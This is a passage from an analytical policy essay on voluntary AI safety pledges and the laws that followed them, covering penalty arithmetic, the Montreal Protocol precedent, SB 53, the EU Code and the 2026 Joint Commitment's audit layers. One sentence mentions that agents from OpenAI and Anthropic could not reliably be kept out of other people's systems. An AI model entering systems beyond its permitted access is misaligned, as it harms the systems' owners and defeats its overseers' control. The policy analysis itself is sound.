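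Changes over time would provide better evidence. If the forum published a standard method for one kind of test but not for another, researchers could compare how often companies reported each test before and after. The managerial explanation would be better supported if reporting of the first test improved while legal penalties stayed the same, even where the results embarrassed companies or delayed a release. The outside audits due under the Joint Commitment could provide similar evidence if the auditors publish enough. An improvement only in easy tasks such as paperwork would support the enforcement school.

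Downs and Jones warn that when greater transparency improves behaviour, researchers often credit reputation, but the parties may instead fear direct retaliation. Where nobody is ready to retaliate, the same transparency would improve behaviour less. This matters for AI companies, which have few ways to punish each other.

### The penalties beside the gain from an earlier release

No company has published what it gained by releasing a model before meeting a safety commitment, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what a delay would cost a leading developer. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, or from about $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion a week on average. If a one-week delay set all of this growth back by a week, it would cost about $0.4 billion in revenue over a quarter,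 and a three-week delay would cost about $1.2 billion.

The true figure could be higher, because a company that falls behind may lose customers for good. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. The figure could also be lower, because customers can keep using the old model while they wait. It also measures sales rather than profits, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

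The table uses the same accounts to gauge the penalties that technology companies have faced under consumer protection law. The largest figure comes from Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. The $942 million figure comes from *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and it is unclear whether the larger sum includes it.

| Penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic took to earn as much, third quarter of 2026 |
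|---|---|---|
| Google, FTC, 2012 | $22.5 million | 3 hours |
| Twitter, FTC, 2022 | $150 million | 20 hours |
| Meta, consumer protection case | $942 million | 5 days |
| Facebook, FTC, 2019 | $5 billion | 27 days |
| Meta, child safety settlement | $18 billion | 98 days |

None of these penalties was for breaking an AI safety pledge. To deter a company from releasing three weeks early for a $1.2 billion gain, a $5 billion fine would need to be about 25% likely, and an $18 billion settlement about 7% likely. A fine the size of Google's would be too small even if it were certain. Since the FTC usually cannot fine a first offender, the chance of a multibillion-dollar penalty for a single broken pledge is probably well below 25%.

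Much smaller penalties could be enough for promises that are easy to keep. Publishing a finished safety report on the day of release takes very little effort, so a few bad headlines or a subpoena might outweigh the benefit of delaying it. For a promise to withhold a valuable model, the only known penalties that are big enough are exclusion from government business and large claims for actual harm, and a company could face either without having broken a pledge.

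## Whether shallow pledges deepen over time

Easy terms and weak penalties would matter less if shallow pledges usually led to deeper ones. Many who welcomed the White House commitments in July 2023 hoped these would. Common Dreams' *White House Deal for Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023) reported that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord called them a "modest, but necessary, step" and that Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology called them "only a first step". Fast Company's *Tech giants pinky-swear to Biden they'll develop AI safely*, however, argued that the technology industry had "made an art of stiff-arming regulators" by promising to regulate itself.

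Three years later, six companies signed another voluntary document at the White House. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

### How a weak agreement might change

Chayes and Chayes gave the hopeful account, that a loose agreement may be the start of more serious attention to a problem. The parties begin by meeting and reporting, which teaches them how large the problem is and which measures work. They appoint staff to keep the promise. Each party sees that the others are complying and worries less about being undercut. The next step is then easier than it would have been at the beginning. For example, a company that has already written a safety framework loses little by accepting a rule on what frameworks must contain.

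The pessimistic account is that the same investments keep the standard low. Companies build their procedures around the existing text and resist changes that would make them start again. Journalists and customers learn to check whether a company has done what the text requires, and a company that has done so has no obvious reason to promise more. The pledge may also take the place of a law, because legislators who oppose one can point to the pledge.

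A law may also impose stricter rules while the pledge stays shallow. The pledge then deserves credit for those rules only if it made the law more likely or better.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known agreement that started shallow and became deep is the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed it in September 1987. Rich countries had to freeze and then, by the late 1990s, halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans.

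Two economic studies suggest that the Montreal Protocol required countries to do little more than they would have done anyway. Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled treaties with no outside enforcer. In his model, a treaty keeps a large membership only when full cooperation would gain the members little more than acting alone. The Montreal Protocol may have been such a case. According to a US government estimate that Barrett later used, the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country made them. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, found that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s, before the treaty required any, were consistent with each country acting in its own interest. They thought the treaty might have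 been mostly symbolic. If countries made those cuts because they expected the treaty to require them, it did more than this finding suggests.

The parties then tightened the terms quickly. In 1990 they agreed that rich countries would end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They later added other chemicals.

Several things made this possible. In March 1988 a scientific panel led by NASA reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and within two weeks DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it would stop making them. Substitutes were becoming available, so stricter limits cost producers less than before. The treaty was also easy to tighten. Its members review the science at least every four years, and a two-thirds vote can speed up cuts to chemicals already listed, binding even countries that voted against them.

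The Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, which gave those countries a reason to join. In 1990 the members set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. It started at $160 million for three years and would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992.

This history partly supports both schools of compliance. New knowledge and financial help mattered, as the managerial school would expect, but the treaty included trade restrictions from the beginning. Its first version required only shallow cuts but had a penalty and a procedure for tightening, so it is a poor precedent for a pledge with neither. Cheap substitutes also removed much of the temptation to cheat. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a safety test or safeguard so quick and cheap that companies lost nothing by using it.

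### Penalties, depth and the number of members

In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1998), Downs reported a correlation of 0.74 between the depth of environmental agreements and their enforcement. Variation in enforcement is associated with a little over half of the variation in depth.

The figure does not show whether depth or enforcement came first. Governments may accept deep terms only when penalties exist, as the 1996 model implies, or governments that care a lot about a problem may want both deep terms and penalties. In either case, an agreement that became much deeper without gaining any enforcement would be unusual.

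The number of initial members also matters. A group that needs everyone's agreement can go only as far as its least willing member, so Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that states can often achieve more by starting with a few committed members and admitting others later than by including everyone from the start.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies would accept depths of at most 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1. A pledge that all five sign can have a depth of only 1, for a total of 5 across the companies. If the three most willing companies start without the others, they can agree on a depth of 6, for a total of 18. If the other two later join on the same terms, perhaps because large customers insist on it, the total rises to 30.

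The sum assumes that each member's restraint helps regardless of what outsiders do. This is roughly true of pollution but less so of AI, where one careless outsider could cause a catastrophe or take the careful companies' customers. This is a good reason to include every leading developer in a pledge, but including them all requires easier terms.

### From the White House list to binding law

Since 2024, governments have added binding law to the voluntary commitments. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its Code of Practice, published a month earlier, is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators have also taken up the subject in SB 315.

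| Instrument | Most precise duty | Who sets the thresholds | Outside checks | Reporting | Largest penalty | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | A report at each significant release | No thresholds | Outside red-teaming, no audit | Public reports on models | None | 16 signatories |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A framework by February 2025 | Each company | An explanation of outsiders' role, if any | Public framework and updates | None | 20 signatories |
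| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Each company, for four named kinds of risk | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Mainly to the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | Signatories; the Act also binds other companies |
| California's SB 53, 2026 | Reports of critical incidents within 15 days | Each company | None required | Public framework and model reports; incidents to the state | $1 million per violation | Developers of very large models, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
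| New York's RAISE Act, 2027 | Reports of incidents within 72 hours | Each company | None required | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Similar to California's |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | None in the text | No thresholds | An outside audit of controls | To the company's board | None | Six signatories |

Precision has increased most in the laws. The voluntary texts contain one firm deadline in total, while the laws set deadlines in days and hours. The laws also introduce penalties, though those in the two states are small. A $1 million penalty equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The European fine can reach 3% of annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for a company that earned at that rate for a year. A three-week delay might cost the same company $1.2 billion. The maximum fine would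 therefore deter an early release that broke the Act if the company thought the fine at least about 60% likely. The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

Companies still set their own thresholds wherever an instrument requires them, as they did under the Seoul commitments. The European Code comes closest to limiting this freedom, because it names four risks that every signatory must address: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Outside auditing has not grown steadily stricter either. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An early version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the provision before passing the bill.

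### What the laws took from the companies' frameworks

Most of SB 53's main duties had a voluntary forerunner:

| Subject | Before the law | What SB 53 added |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The Seoul commitments and the companies' own policies | A legal duty to publish one, review it yearly and follow it |
| Changes to the framework | The Seoul text called for reasons | 30 days to publish a material change and its justification |
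| Security of model weights | The White House list and the Seoul text | A public description of the company's practices |
| Reports on new models | The White House list | A deadline: at or before release |
| Models used only inside the company | Some frameworks | Regular summaries of risk assessments for the state |
| Serious incidents | A promise to work toward sharing information | A report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
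| Staff who report dangers | A few companies' internal channels | Legal protection from retaliation |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | General consumer law | A specific ban |

In 2025, Google published its first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after releasing the model. That delay broke no clear deadline then, but it would probably break SB 53's reporting deadline now.

A large developer can now face a civil penalty for breaking its own framework, even though the state did not write it. This makes an existing promise more binding without making it deeper. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, and they can still loosen the framework if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

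The most demanding promise in the Seoul text, to halt if a model's risks stay above the thresholds, is in neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it does not impose a general duty to stop. A company that promises a halt in its framework is bound by that promise until the company removes it. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators dropped it when they amended the RAISE Act. The European Code does include such a rule, allowing signatories to go ahead only if they judge a model's systemic risks acceptable, though by criteria they define themselves.

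### Whether the pledges caused the laws

The EU decided to regulate AI before the companies made their pledges. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament voted for rules on general-purpose models in June 2023, a month before the first companies signed at the White House. The companies' frameworks may well have influenced the Code, which relies on a similar document, but they cannot be the reason the EU had a law for the Code to interpret.

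The influence on content is clearer in California. In SB 53's findings, legislators wrote that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient, and they used both points as reasons for a law. The companies' example probably owes more to Anthropic's and OpenAI's first frameworks than to the Seoul text. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, three months before Seoul, already required a written safety protocol.

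A voluntary framework can also make a law easier to pass, because a company that has paid for its own safety work may prefer a law that makes its rivals pay too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. This fits the hopeful view that shallow pledges deepen over time, although the law may require little of the companies that supported it.

There is also some evidence for delay. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. It was offering a voluntary arrangement in place of a legal duty, as the displacement account predicts. California did not accept this as a general exemption. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it regulated models by size and ignored how risky their uses were, not that the companies' pledges were sufficient. According to AI Central,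 a newsletter critical of the large laboratories, OpenAI had reversed its opposition to California safety bills by September 2026.

The delay argument is strongest at the federal level. The Biden administration presented its 2023 list as a step towards rules, describing the commitments in the White House text as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". It also said it would prepare an executive order and seek legislation, as the law firm Akin noted in *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. The order came that October and required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and security measures to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, when Congress had passed no comparable law, so part of the voluntary list had a binding federal counterpart for less than 15 months.

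In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI* reported that he also asked his advisers to draft a federal framework that would override such laws. His next major order, in June 2026, asked companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and that the final order rules out using the scheme to create mandatory licensing. The order was a response to alarm about Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, rather than to any failure to keep the 2023 promises.

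House Speaker Mike Johnson has called for voluntary commitments, while other members of Congress have introduced bills with mandatory safeguards, according to Common Dreams. Johnson prefers a pledge to a law, which is a plain case of pledges displacing regulation. But he and Trump had other reasons to oppose regulation, including competition with China, so Congress might have done nothing even without the pledges. On balance, the companies' frameworks shaped what the state laws require, but incidents and politics had more influence on whether governments passed laws at all.

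### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026 with leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were among them. The document is one page long and, by AI Central's count, has 308 words. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reproduced its four layers of control:

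1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. They also ensure that models do not gain access to technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team ensures that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
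4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty or penalty and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance (National Law Review, *Trump's AI Accord*).

The signatories write that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers, which is weaker wording than "commitment" suggests. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments argued that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken such a sentence. The official found "will" only in a promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices, so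 on that reading the companies could comply by holding meetings.

This goes slightly too far. After calling the controls and audits critical, the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The four layers are therefore promises, though without dates or details. The Homeland Security Newswire article still seems right that the document is less detailed than the 2023 list. The document doesn't mention watermarks, bug bounties or public reports, and it sets no threshold at which a company would have to stop.

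#### Do the companies already do what it asks?

AI Central claims that every signatory already operated all four layers. If so, the document had no depth when they signed it. The claim is most plausible for the first layer, since all six companies had published frameworks for managing severe risks. But the summer's incidents showed that OpenAI and Anthropic could not reliably keep their agents out of other people's systems, so they would have to improve to do what the first layer describes.

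Practice varied for the other layers. OpenAI has had a safety committee on its board since 2024, and Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviews of its procedures. But Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute found that several frameworks lacked internal or independent audits, so the third layer probably required something new of several signatories. The document looks shallow for Anthropic and OpenAI and may be moderately deep for xAI and Nvidia, if they carry it out.

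AI Central also argues that the companies signed less than they had publicly demanded. That is true of Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for slower development and evaluators embedded in the companies, and of OpenAI, which had asked for mandatory national rules, but not of Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, called such fears a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware. A text that both Amodei and Huang could sign was bound to require less than Amodei wanted, which is the problem with large memberships that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described.

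#### Who audits the controls, and against what

An auditor under the third layer assesses whether a company's controls work "as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A system designed to check one in every hundred connections that the company's agents make to outside computers would pass if it checked that many, even if the unchecked connections included a break-in. National Law Review notes that the accord sets no detailed technical standards for what auditors must test and does not name who will conduct the audits.

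The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that letting companies choose auditors who need no government licence avoids the usual problems of government-run licensing and lowers the risk that overly prescriptive rules will harm innovation. It also suggests that audit records would help courts distinguish recklessness from a true accident. A company that ignored its auditor's warnings would look much worse after an accident, which could make the pledge more than symbolic.

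But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by an auditor, calls for rules on auditors, partly to protect those who do the job properly from being undercut by those who do not. ISO 14001 auditors at least had a written standard to check plants against, but the accord's auditors will have one only if the companies write it at the meetings they promised to hold.

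#### What has happened since

The companies met members of Trump's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on the first dates, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to hire an auditor by the end of December, form an internal team, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. The companies also committed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on the fourth layer is weaker, since they only "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then.

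These dates make the pledge more precise, and so somewhat deeper, within ten weeks of its signing. They also count against AI Central's claim, because a company that already had the team and the auditor would not need to form a team or hire an auditor. The dates do not show whether the audits will be good or whether anyone outside the companies and the government will see the results.

The task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, may add more. It was due to report on the opportunities and risks of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by about the beginning of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At its first meeting, the group planned ways for laboratories to warn the government in advance and to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks systematically. It did not discuss new laws or regulations, according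 to UA.News' *Trump task force to commission report on AI risks*.

#### The line about future laws

The signatories also write that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." On the hopeful account, this is how a pledge should develop, with companies trying out the controls before legislators require them of everyone. AI Central reads the sentence as a plan to lock in the leading companies' advantage. In its view, the signatories would have written the rules in advance and shown that they could meet them, while smaller companies and developers of open models would have to pay for new teams and audits.

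The concern is reasonable, but a federal law could address it by applying most duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as California does. The larger danger is that Congress could copy a shallow text into law and also override the states. A federal law that required only the four layers could replace California's rules on public reports and incidents with audits that the public never sees. One federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, goes further than the accord by combining independent audits with transparency requirements and security tests, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

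### Whether the pledges themselves have deepened

Later versions of the White House list added nothing to what signatories had to do, apart from a new scope clause for the companies that joined in September 2023. The Seoul text has gained four signatories but no new duties, and several companies have loosened the frameworks they wrote under it. Neither pledge has anything like the Montreal Protocol's regular reviews and binding votes, and governments had to write a new document to ask for more.

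Each new document added some commitments and dropped others. The Seoul text added frameworks and the promise to halt, but shortened the 2023 list. The Joint Commitment added outside audits and a role for the board, but dropped thresholds and the promise to halt. A company that signed all three is still bound by its earlier promises, at least on paper, so its total obligations have grown. xAI, which did not sign the 2023 list, has never made a detailed promise to the White House about public safety reports.

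The newest pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security of late 2026, has the support of ten companies and several governments, including France and Canada. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere had signed it, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down systems when things go wrong. A promise to shut down a product that customers already pay for could be deeper than anything in the Joint Commitment, depending on who decides that things have gone wrong.

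Mistral signed the new pledge, but there is reason for caution because in mid-2026 it still had not published the full framework it promised at Seoul. Nobody has explained how governments would enforce the new pledge. Global News reported in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that the signatories also plan a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format. If they build it, outsiders could directly compare different companies' models, which neither the 2023 list nor the Seoul text made possible.
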